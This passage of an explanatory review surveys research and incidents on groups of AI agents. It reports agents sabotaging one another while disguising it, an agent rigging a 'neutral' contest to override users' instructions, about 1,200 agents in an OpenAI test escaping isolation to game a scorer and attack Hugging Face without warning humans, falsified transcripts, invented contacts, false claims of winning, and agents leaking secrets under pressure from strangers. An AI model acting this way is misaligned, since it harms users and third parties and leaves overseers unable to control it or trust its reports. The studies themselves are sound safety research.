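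Coordinators respected the request in 88% of runs with Opus 5 and 75% with Sonnet 5, compared with 44% and 37% for talking teams. Coordinators also did better than teams in the nine scenarios where the request involved somebody's safety, such as eating early because of a medication schedule.

In 94 to 99% of the orders that teams completed, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request, so forgetting to pass it on was rarely the problem. But an agent doesn't see a new message until its next turn, and the request had arrived in time in only 47 to 67% of cases. Orders met the request 56 to 68% of the time when it had arrived in time, compared with 19 to 36% when it hadn't. Teams did worse than the Claude coordinators even when the request arrived in time, so late messages explain only part of the gap.

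In 65 to 77% of runs, depending on the model, agents also changed the order in ways that went against the request, for instance by removing an item that its owner wanted. In more than half of the runs with Claude models, an agent made an unfounded claim about somebody. Opus 5, one of the two models being judged, identified these claims, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against human ones.

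To test remedies, Paliskara and colleagues reran cases that teams had failed. A second attempt with no changes succeeded 45.5% of the time with Opus 5 and 30.3% with Sonnet 5, so a useful remedy has to beat those rates. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference. Blocking the order until the agent had read its waiting messages raised the success rates to 73.1% and 62.3%. A lead had helped with the token budget, where nobody was setting priorities, but couldn't help much when the agent placing the order hadn't read its messages.

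Written house rules against ordering too early and changing other people's items also helped. They raised the teams' success rates to 58% and 61% in new runs, but most runs still included a change that went against the request.

### Two agents writing code

Agents that work on the same program can interfere with each other's work even when nothing is scarce. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. Each agent adds a different feature to a copy of the same code on its own machine. It can't see its partner's work, but the two can exchange messages at any time. A program then merges their changes and tests both features. The two features are always compatible, but in 77.3% of tasks the researchers' own solutions conflicted and had to be merged carefully. For comparison, a single agent also builds both features.

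In the January 2026 version of Khatua and colleagues' paper, pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, around half as often as a single agent. In the version presented at a conference in October, they put the average drop at 30% or more. They also found that the best models' pairs failed about half the time on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone. Human pairs working under the same restrictions solved nine out of ten tasks, compared with three out of ten for agents, so dividing the work doesn't have to cause this many failures.

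The January version includes a breakdown based on 50 failed attempts:

| Cause | Share | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | An agent knows its partner's plan but works as if the partner weren't carrying it out |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent doesn't do what it promised |
| Communication | 26% | Agents leave out information or don't answer questions |

The newer version combines expectation and commitment into one category and adds another for difficulty with the tools programmers use to track and merge changes. The percentages are a rough guide because they depend on how researchers classify failures that often have several causes.

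Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, but pairs did no better with messages than without them. Messaging did reduce conflicting edits, especially when an agent shared a plan in its first message. However, agreeing on who edits which lines isn't enough. One pair divided the lines successfully but still failed because the agents never discussed which values their code should use.

In a small test with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each agent had the same independent chance of spoiling the result, we would expect about 57% with three and 47% with four. The steeper fall suggests that each additional agent also made the others' work harder.

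Newer models have narrowed the gap. A follow-up report from the project in May, CooperBench (2026), gives results for GPT-5.5:

| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents with shared access to the code | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| One agent | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two agents, one of them the lead, with a shared task list and notes | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

The five-point difference between the plain pairs and the single agent could be due to chance, but the ten-point difference between the two kinds of pair probably isn't. The lead mainly helped by combining both features into one working version, which took about two minutes after its partner finished. In a smaller test, removing the shared notes cut successes from 31 of 50 tasks to 15 of 46. In the plain pairs, 32% of tasks ended with two identical submissions, because the agents had copied each other's work and lost one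 of the features.

The follow-up also used different software to run the agents, so the model may not account for all of the improvement. *The Collaboration Gap*, which tested 32 models on mazes, is further evidence that models can do well alone and worse in pairs, but it predates these coding results.

Members of the CooperBench team argue in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) that better prompts won't be enough and that models will have to be trained to collaborate. Training may well be necessary for agents that meet without any agreed structure. But GPT-5.5 gained ten points from a lead, a task list and shared notes, with no extra training.

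### Is a coordinator a fair comparison?

A coordinator has advantages that separate agents can't easily match. It sees every request from the start, has no single user to favour and never has to wait for a message. In the dinner scenario, it could also read all four colleagues' private notes, including notes about their health. Many people wouldn't want to share an agent on those terms, and competing companies could hardly do so.

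The choice of scenarios also favours the coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues screened the clinic scenarios so that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed in 80% of cases. This screening excludes scenarios too hard for a coordinator but keeps those that are hard only for teams.

A higher group score doesn't mean that every user is better off. When a budget is too small, the plan with the highest total value may give some users nothing. Those users might prefer an agent that argues for them, even if the group gets less done.

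The comparison is still useful because it shows how much of a team's shortfall comes from splitting the work between agents. With the token budget, Opus 5's talking teams fell 70 points short of the best possible plan and its coordinator fell 36 points short, so about half of the shortfall would remain if one agent ran everything. Sonnet 5's teams fell 88 points short and its coordinator 68. An employer choosing between one shared agent and one for each employee would also want to know which works better, whatever the reason.

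For some models, the coordinator's lead in the clinic results seems to come partly from its better information. When each agent received all the facts about its own patient, the lead shrank to four points or less for three of the five models but stayed at 10 to 12 points for the other two. CooperBench's human pairs are a fairer standard in this respect, because they worked under the same restrictions as the agents.

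Teams with better instructions beat the coordinator in several environments, so its performance isn't an upper limit for teams. Researchers would need to give the coordinator the same instructions to separate their effect from that of having several agents. They could also show every team agent all the requests while leaving each one responsible for its own user. If the gap between the teams and the coordinator remained, unequal access to the requests couldn't be the cause.

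### Working together by staying apart

Larger groups of agents can avoid conflicts over shared code by sharing very little of it. In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent had its own machine, and they all shared a forum and a code repository. Agents added code to the game by opening pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into the main version.

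Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that made it into the game and how much code the agents shared. If agent $a$ wrote a fraction $w_{af}$ of file $f$, its code-sharing score is

$$s_a = \frac{\sum_f w_{af}\,(1-w_{af})}{\sum_f w_{af}}$$

An agent's score is the average fraction of the files it worked on that other agents wrote, weighted by the fraction the agent wrote itself. An agent that wrote half of each of two files scores 0.5, while one that wrote a whole file and a tenth of another scores about 0.08.

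The older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but merged little of their work. In swarms of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, and they abandoned many that conflicted with others. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work, but the typical agent worked almost entirely in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared code.

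Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview kept to separate files, so their success at merging work doesn't by itself show that they learned to cooperate. Working separately isn't necessarily a fault, since human programmers also divide large projects to avoid getting in each other's way. But the parts still have to form a good game, and none of the swarms produced one. The games ran at the wrong speed for people, had confusing interfaces and were hard to learn. Anthropic reports no quality scores, so it isn't clear whether Sonnet 5's closer collaboration led to a better game.

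Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. The agents in a swarm already shared a goal, and the games were poor more because of the models' taste than because of who was in charge.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to each rewrite the same Python program in a different language, so they couldn't all carry out their instructions. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

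All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work and protected their own, sometimes while disguising what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the endings into four categories:

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent ends the conflict by locking the others out |
| Passivity | All but one of the agents give up |
| Truce | All the agents agree to stop or to settle the matter some other way |
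| Not settled | The conflict is still going on when time runs out |

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The 98% reflects only how the conflicts ended, and includes some runs in which one agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and made peace. A user whose system was unavailable in the meantime might not consider that a success. The agents were also copies of one model, which may make it easier for them to accept each other's proposals.

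In many of the truces, across several models, the agents removed their harmful code, explained the misunderstanding and asked a person to decide. In several runs with Mythos 5, they instead held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. One agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

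At most one of the three instructions could be carried out, so two users would be disappointed. If the agents stop and ask, the people responsible can still choose which instruction to follow. If the agents hold a contest instead, they make that choice themselves, using a criterion their users never agreed to, and the fastest program might be in a language that nobody at the company knows how to maintain.

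Both endings stop the agents from fighting, but only the first leaves the users in control. Anthropic counts both as truces and doesn't report how many there were of each, so we can't tell from the 98% figure how often Mythos 5 left the choice to people.

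## What have agents done when they met on the open internet?

When Anthropic gave three agents incompatible instructions, it knew each agent's instructions and could repeat the conflict 120 times. Someone watching agents on a public website usually doesn't know their instructions or models, and sees each event only once.

The observer also has no control group. Suppose 60% of the agents on a forum use a certain phrase. If the same models use it 55% of the time when they write alone, reading one another's posts explains only about five of those 60 percentage points. Someone observing a live site can measure only the first figure, because the second requires an experiment in which the models write alone.

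Human influence is also hard to rule out. An agent's owner can dictate a post word for word, suggest a topic, or write a personality file that leads to the post weeks later, and in every case the text appears under the agent's name. Still, observation shows agents with real tools behaving in ways that nobody thought to test for.

### Who was posting on Moltbook?

Researchers began studying Moltbook, a social network for agents, within weeks of its opening in January 2026. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 of its agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, settled on norms specific to their communities and enforced those norms across community boundaries. Feng and colleagues compare this with people's sensitivity to incentives and tendency to conform.

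The size of the population depends on who counts as a member. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) gives 2.8 million registered agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments, while around 200,000 agents were verified. Even if no agent posted twice, at least 1.3 million registered agents had never written a post.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in the interaction loop. The site is meant to work that way, but this doesn't establish who decided what the agents would post. Agents register with an API key, a code that identifies them to the site, and don't have to be linked to their human operators. The security company Wiz reported that an exposed database had revealed millions of keys. The title of its report, cited in *Form Without Function* (2026), calls Moltbook "The AI Social Network Any Human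 Can Control".

The timing of a post is a partial clue to whether an agent or its owner prompted it. Moltbook grew out of the community around OpenClaw, free software for running agents. By default, OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist, as Shapira, Wendler and colleagues explain in *Agents of Chaos*. A person is less likely to have just dictated a post that fits this schedule. But a person may have written the checklist, so timing can at best suggest who started an action, and it is little help in working out who chose the action's aim. Readers can't cleanly separate the agents' conduct from their owners' using public posts alone.

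### What comments and votes can measure

*Let There Be Claws* (2026) analyses Moltbook using two kinds of network. A co-participation network links agents that took part in the same thread. A directed-comment network has an arrow from each commenter to the agent it responded to. The paper urges caution in interpreting both.

The choice matters a great deal. Suppose 12 agents each leave one comment under a post by a thirteenth, and nobody answers anybody. Linking every pair of participants produces 78 links, which looks like a close community. The directed network has only 12 arrows, all pointing at the author of the post. A common measure of mutual exchange is reciprocity:

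$$R = \frac{\text{arrows matched by an arrow in the other direction}}{\text{all arrows}}$$

In this example $R$ is 0. If the author answers three of the commenters, there are 15 arrows, six of which belong to mutual pairs, and $R$ rises to 0.4. An agent told to answer every comment would still score well, regardless of what the comments said. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) therefore asks whether posting there is meaningfully social or largely "an as-if performance".

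*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Wang et al., 2026) found that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, a more unequal distribution than in human social and economic systems. The average post in that group therefore got about 260 times as many upvotes as the average post outside it. Upvotes are a rough measure of influence, because they measure approval but not whether a post changed what other agents did.

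The shared norms that Feng and colleagues found could come from imitation or enforcement, but copies of a few models might also write alike from the start. A researcher could test this by giving the same models the same topics without showing them other agents' posts.

### Helping the other side in the AI Village

In the AI Village, outsiders know more about what the agents were supposed to do. Sage, a British non-profit, started the project in April 2025 with four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It sets the agents' goals and lets the public watch them work online. When Hindustan Times published *Bot on earth?*, the project had 11 agents, including some from Google.

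Most of the models cooperated even when Sage asked them to compete. Adam Binksmith, Sage's director, told the newspaper that the agents often shared answers and helped one another in hacking challenges and races to win video games. If each agent had been representing a different user, it would have failed that user by giving answers to a rival. The agents may have given little weight to winning, or lost track of the instruction to compete. Sage could test this by giving the winner something useful for its next task, such as extra running time, and checking whether the agents stopped helping one another.

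Projects with a shared goal had other problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro appointed itself "team coordinator" and ordered Claude Opus 4.1 to stop working on a document. OpenAI's o3, which had to find a venue for an event, invented a list of 93 contacts. False reports like this can do more damage in a group, because other agents may build on them. They also mean that the agents' own accounts can't be used to score a contest. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 claimed to have won a tile-matching game after clicking on tiles that didn't match.

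All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Sage kept adding new models and retiring old ones, so a change in the group's behavior from one month to the next could come from the task or from the new members.

### When a stranger gives the orders

In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, file storage and access to the chat service Discord. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them fail. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and shared one Discord server, and two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. Each agent had an owner, but other people and in some cases other agents could also write to it.

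One researcher asked Ash, another person's agent, to keep a fictional password secret. After Ash revealed that the secret existed, she asked it to delete the email containing the password, but it had no tool to do this. She kept pressing, and Ash proposed resetting its whole email account. After she approved this twice, Ash reset the account and lost access to its mail. It did not properly check that the secret was gone.

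This failure arose when a stranger's request conflicted with the owner's interests, so a test with a single user couldn't have exposed it. In other cases, agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, picked up unsafe practices from one another, and passed on libellous claims.

Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures exist, which takes only one clear example of each. They didn't try to estimate how often the failures occur, and 20 experts looking for weaknesses will find more than ordinary users would. The agents also had unusually broad permissions, and OpenClaw's security advice warns against using it with several people at once.

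People started most of the agents' actions. The agents rarely used their scheduling tools to pursue a goal on their own, even when told to act independently. This makes it more plausible that owners also prompted much of the activity on Moltbook, which had opened only days before the trial began.

### A message board for 1,200 agents

In July 2026, agents in an incident at OpenAI acted without such prompting. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent one another over 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. Around 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

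These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They examined the records at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. About 95% of the agents involved ran on one unreleased research model and nearly all the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the incident was close to self-play.

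Many of the agents had tasks that an error in the test had made impossible to complete as intended, so they shared an interest in finding a general way to trick the automated scorer into passing them. Such a method would be a public good, but Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of free-riding. Agents freely shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks.

One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with the coordinator, but the sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

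The agents also developed rules. They used words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with one another. One agent announced a countdown before taking over from a teammate that had stopped responding, and the teammate later thanked it. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 began using cryptographic signatures to prove who they were.

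Agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes twice. Nobody used the first one, but about five hours later another agent created its own, and the idea spread. In one transcript, an agent inspects a mailbox, describes it as a new convention and sets up one for itself. The transcript is much stronger evidence of social learning than similar posts on Moltbook, because the investigators could see what the agent had read and how it had reasoned before it acted.

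### How investigators inferred motives

Wijk and colleagues had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning that agents wrote before acting. They traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. In a random sample of 100 messages, well over 95% came from agents whose transcripts they had.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading. These sorted the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons, and these are some of the results:

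| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Follow an assignment or divide the work | 25 |
| Help peers or return a favour | 21 |

Most of these agents therefore had a reason related to passing their own tasks, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and when it analysed transcripts it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases the investigators found were small tests.

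OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, and it limited how much of the agents' reasoning Wijk and colleagues could quote. They state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment from OpenAI but used free computing credits worth around $400,000.

### Did any agent object?

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this seldom stopped them. One wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

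Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that judged the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another avoided a step it considered too risky for Hugging Face but otherwise carried on. In a third case, an agent asked the board for consent to email a real person and request access to a dataset. A second agent vetoed the email as an attempt at manipulation and the first one obeyed, so the board's rules could restrain agents as well as organise them.

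No agent warned a human. An automated search of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so. Some decided that reporting wasn't their job, while others saw no way to reach anyone and didn't look for one. The agents may have stayed silent partly because they had no obvious way to report. An experimenter could test this by giving some groups a button for contacting a supervisor.

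### Giving up a task for the group

Some agents ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing. Others looked for volunteers among agents with little computing budget left. One agent promised to take part and then tried to delay. Another urged it to "please honor commit", and it appears to have gone ahead.

Such a sacrifice doesn't require much concern for others. Suppose an agent thinks it has a probability $p$ of passing, and that its experiment would raise the chances of $n$ other agents by $q$ each. If it gives another agent's success a weight of $w$ compared with its own, it will volunteer when

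$$w\,n\,q > p$$

With $n = 300$ and $q = 0.01$, an agent that estimates its own chances at 3% will volunteer if $w$ is above 0.01, while one that estimates them at 60% will volunteer only if $w$ is above 0.2.

Many of the volunteers believed their chances were close to zero because they had seen an answer that the group had obtained improperly, and assumed the scorer would disqualify them for it. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented a check for this, so the agents may have given up more than they realised. But the agent that first proposed one of these experiments removed its own version minutes before submitting its work, because the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit to the others.

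The story returned to the news in November, when i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) presented an analysis by Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University. Rubin analyzed cases that METR had already documented, so the article doesn't add independent evidence that sacrifices were common. He offers three hypotheses: models trained to be agreeable may give in to repeated pressure, they may imitate the self-sacrifice in human writing, or their training may have rewarded group success.

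Transcripts can't show which explanation is correct. The investigators had no access to the research model, so they couldn't rerun the situation without the pressure. According to The Decoder, a full inquiry as METR envisages it would also involve checking whether specific training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and could take weeks or months.

### From one incident to a rate

The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents are in the denominator:

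| Group | Share that joined |
|---|---|
| 533 agents active on the board as the attack spread | Over 90% |
| About 1,200 agents that used the board at any time | About 58% |
| All agents launched, if there were at least 20,000 | At most 3.5% |

These figures don't measure how often an ordinary agent would join such a board if it came across one, because agents mostly found this one while already looking for ways to cheat.

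The agents also read the same messages and mostly ran on the same model, so their decisions weren't independent. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two agents' decisions, $n$ agents provide about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Nobody has measured $\rho$ here, but at 0.1, the 533 agents would count as about ten. At 0.5, they would count as two.

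The incident does establish that agents can organise themselves on a large scale without anyone asking them to. The message board is also unlikely to have been a fluke, because OpenAI had erased an earlier board on July 6, and agents it launched afterwards built at least two more. The founder of the main one didn't know about the other. But the agents shared a software system and knew they were being tested, so we can't tell from this how often agents in ordinary use would do the same.

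The incident inspired an experiment by the company AE Studio, in which coding agents had to repair a pricing service while protecting a secret key. They could visit a forum where other agents had the solution but demanded the key and asked visitors to run an untrusted program. According to TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys*, the coding agents revealed the key in 15% of the 181 trials and ran the program in 24%. With ordinary forums, the figures were 2% and 0%.

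GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, although its true failure rate could be as high as about 6%. Many of the leaks came from cheaper models. The experiment shows that other agents' demands can change what an agent does, but it doesn't show that such demands caused the conduct at OpenAI, where the models and the pressures were different.

### Four lessons and their critics

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems, published Anderson's analysis of the incident, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, on August 26. METR released its findings the same day, so Anderson worked from less complete evidence. The analysis also draws on two other cases. In one, the UK's AI Security Institute found copies of Claude Mythos 5 coordinating across separate test runs through public code repositories. In the other, a hacking group divided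 its work among Claude agents so that each part looked harmless. The hacking case is weak evidence about whether agents choose to cooperate, because people arranged the cooperation.

Anderson's first lesson is that safe agents don't necessarily make a safe group. An experiment by Anthropic and the MATS research programme supports this. In all 12 of its simulated business and software tasks, teams did better than a single agent on the commercial goal and worse on ethics. In one task, a bank wanted more profit from new loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers and scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team planned to target low-income areas and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. But Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) reports that the ethical gap was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5 than with two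 older models, so the gap depends at least partly on the model. Anderson also acknowledges that the agents on OpenAI's board were already misbehaving when they found it, so the group may have attracted such agents more than it created them.

Anderson also argues that copies of a model can all go wrong in the same situation, even if none has a lasting harmful goal, so he wants models from a different family to monitor agents. METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol to examine an incident involving the same model illustrates the difficulty. Anderson also cites work by Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that the spread of bad behaviour between agents is currently easy to limit. But he suspects that bad behaviour produced in a laboratory may be less contagious than ideas that arise naturally in a swarm.

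The most speculative lesson is that uncontrolled groups will tend towards ambitious goals. Agents with such goals have more reason to recruit others because they need more help, and persistent groups are more likely to survive attempts to remove them. Anderson calls the evidence mixed, because OpenAI's agents kept to the narrow aim of passing their test. METR's findings also fit that narrow aim, since the board's main coordinator seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after agents it assigned found no connection between the company's systems and the programs used in the test.

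Anderson warns that training against one failure can encourage another. Agents that learn to take orders from a coordinating agent may defer too readily to a group. Training agents to resist hostile ones may make them more ruthless, and he links this to the cartels and lies in Vending-Bench Arena. He reports that this conduct disappeared when Anthropic left the relevant training out of Opus 4.8, although Andon Labs still saw that model join some cartels.

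*Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, offers a rival explanation, though it isn't a reply to Anderson. It blames developers for rewarding narrow measures such as completed tasks and test scores, which can teach models to cheat. Developers could test whether the group matters too by giving the same model the same impossible tasks with and without a message board. Agents should cheat less when they can't see what their peers are doing if the group matters, and about as readily if the rewards are the whole explanation.

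## Which rules and cues make a group of agents cooperate?

To get agents to cooperate, people can try to change the agents or the situation the agents face. A team lead and clearer instructions helped agents that shared a budget or a clinic's calendar, but people can't write the instructions for a stranger's agent. A cooperation mechanism is a rule added to a game that can give even an agent that cares only about its own payoff a reason to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues built CoopEval to compare several mechanisms on the same games and models.

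### Four games and four mechanisms

Two of CoopEval's games are the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game with three players and a multiplier of 1.5. The other two also have two players:

- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller gets that amount. If not, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Both would do well at 5, but a seller who names 4 against a 5 earns 6. The same temptation leads from 4 to 3 and from 3 to 2.
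- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money while a partner decides whether to share the returns. If both cooperate, each gets 10, and if neither does, each gets 4. If the investor pays and the partner keeps everything, the partner gets 20 and the investor gets nothing.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. All six date from 2025 or earlier. They were instructed to maximise their own points.

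| Mechanism | What it adds to the game |
|---|---|
| Repetition | The same players may meet again, with an 80% chance of another round, and they see what everyone did in the last three rounds |
| Reputation | Players may also play again, but with new partners each time, whose recent record they can see |
| Mediation | Players can let a mediator choose for them, and they know its plan in advance |
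| Contracts | Players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does |

The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, all of them voted, and the proposal with the most approvals was used in the game. A contract took effect only if every player then signed it.

### How a contract changes the best choice

Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who defects alone will pay the cooperator 1.5. The player choosing a row then gets:

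| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 |
| Defect | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 1 |

Cooperating is now worth 0.5 more whatever the partner does. If both players cooperate, no money changes hands. Any payment above 1 works, because a player gains 1 by defecting. CoopEval allowed only whole numbers, so its agents would have needed a payment of at least 2. In the public goods game, a player gains only 0.5 by holding back, so a payment of 1 is enough.

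A mediator can get the same result without payments. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If your partner delegates, you get 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. If your partner doesn't, the mediator defects for you, so delegating is never worse than defecting.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can work in principle. If every player prefers an outcome to some Nash equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism has an equilibrium that gives the players that outcome's payoffs. For repetition and reputation, the chance of another round must be high enough. The proof for reputation also requires a complete record, including how each partner's earlier partners had behaved.

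The players in these equilibria keep to the better outcome until somebody deviates, and then return to the original equilibrium. The threat to return is credible because it's in their interest to carry it out.

The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual defection, with everyone rejecting every contract, is also an equilibrium. The agents in the experiments also saw only three rounds of history. For that case, Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker result that doesn't require the threats to be credible.

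### Which mechanisms worked

The table shows group welfare on a scale where 0% means everybody defects and 100% means everybody cooperates. The averages are as published, and the figures for single games are derived from the published payoffs. The two versions of reputation are a short record, which lists a partner's own past games, and a long record, which adds those of the partner's earlier partners.

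| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods, three players | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6% | 9% | 3% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 36% | 89% | 33% | 59% |
| Reputation, short record | 41% | 4% | 67% | 17% | 32% |
| Reputation, long record | 36% | 2% | 43% | 10% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 67% | 81% | 47% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 80% |

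Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected, whether or not it used reasoning. Contracts and mediation worked best on average. One good proposal was often enough, since the agents could vote for it even if their own proposals were poor.

Repetition had much less effect when partners changed every round. The models did slightly worse when they saw a long record of a partner's past, although in theory it should help by showing whether the partner defected out of greed or to punish someone else. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history.

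The models also responded oddly to the length of the game. In the prisoner's dilemma with the short record, welfare fell from 54% to 32% as the chance of further rounds rose from 70% to 90%, even though a higher chance gives players more reason to protect their reputation. The models don't seem to have calculated what a good reputation would be worth.

Contracts aren't the best choice for every problem. Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt, a two-player game in which cooperating is already the best reply to a partner who cooperates. Agents earned 4.3 points out of a possible 5 with contracts and 4.7 or more with each of the other mechanisms. Contracts apparently confused the weaker models.

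An average across models can also hide one model's poor result. With contracts in the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had cooperated, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Claude's average varied widely between repetitions. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

### When users switch to the models that earn more

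If users choose models by their earnings, cooperative models could disappear. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal shares of the six models and updating the shares 1,000 times. If model $i$ has share $x_i$ and earns $f_i$ against the current population, its next share is

$$x_i' = \frac{x_i\, e^{0.1 f_i}}{\sum_j x_j\, e^{0.1 f_j}}$$

Welfare fell from 7% to 2% without a mechanism, but rose to 99–100% with repetition, mediation or contracts. The calculation doesn't work for reputation, where partners keep changing.

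Selection favoured cooperation here because the mechanisms had made it profitable. In one public goods example with contracts, Qwen earned the second most in the initial mixture but the second least at the end, after the population had changed.

This selection is severe, because if one model consistently earned 0.1 points more than another, its share would grow about 22,000 times as much over 1,000 steps. The simulation also reuses payoffs from games already played, so no model could learn to exploit the others. The simulation is good evidence that the most successful of these six models cooperate with one another under the mechanisms, but it doesn't show what a model trained to beat the mechanisms would do.

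### Do the mechanisms work in larger groups?

CoopEval's only evidence about groups comes from the public goods game. Repetition achieved 33% in that game and 77% in the prisoner's dilemma. The group-size threshold for repeated play doesn't explain this difference, because with these payoffs cooperation can last in both games if the chance of another round is at least 50%, and the actual chance was 80%.

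The third player may have made cooperation harder, but the games also differ in other ways. Repetition worked almost as badly in the traveller's dilemma, which has two players. In both games, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round, when they had no earlier moves to react to. Isolating the effect of group size would require running the same game with two, three and more players.

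Mediation's fall to 47% is probably due in part to the mixture of models, since GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. If each seat is equally likely to go to any of the six models, 44% of pairs contain neither of these two, but only 30% of groups of three do.

If the mediator cooperated when only two of the three players delegated, the third would earn more by free-riding than by joining. The mediator therefore has to require all three to delegate before it cooperates.

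Contracts held up best with three players. Once everyone has signed, a player who holds back is penalized whatever the others do, so nobody has to predict anyone else's choice. But CoopEval's contracts take effect only if every player signs. If each agent independently signs a good contract 95% of the time, the whole group signs in 86% of cases with three agents, 60% with ten and 8% with 50. The results support using contracts in groups of three, but a larger group might need a rule that binds the agents that sign even when others refuse.

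### Telling agents that they are alike

Some cues can change how agents behave without changing the payoffs. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told agents how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own, on a scale from 0% to 100%. They tested nine models, mostly in a two-player prisoner's dilemma played once, and collected ten answers from each model at each similarity level.

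When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated once the score passed a point somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but not at all at the highest scores.

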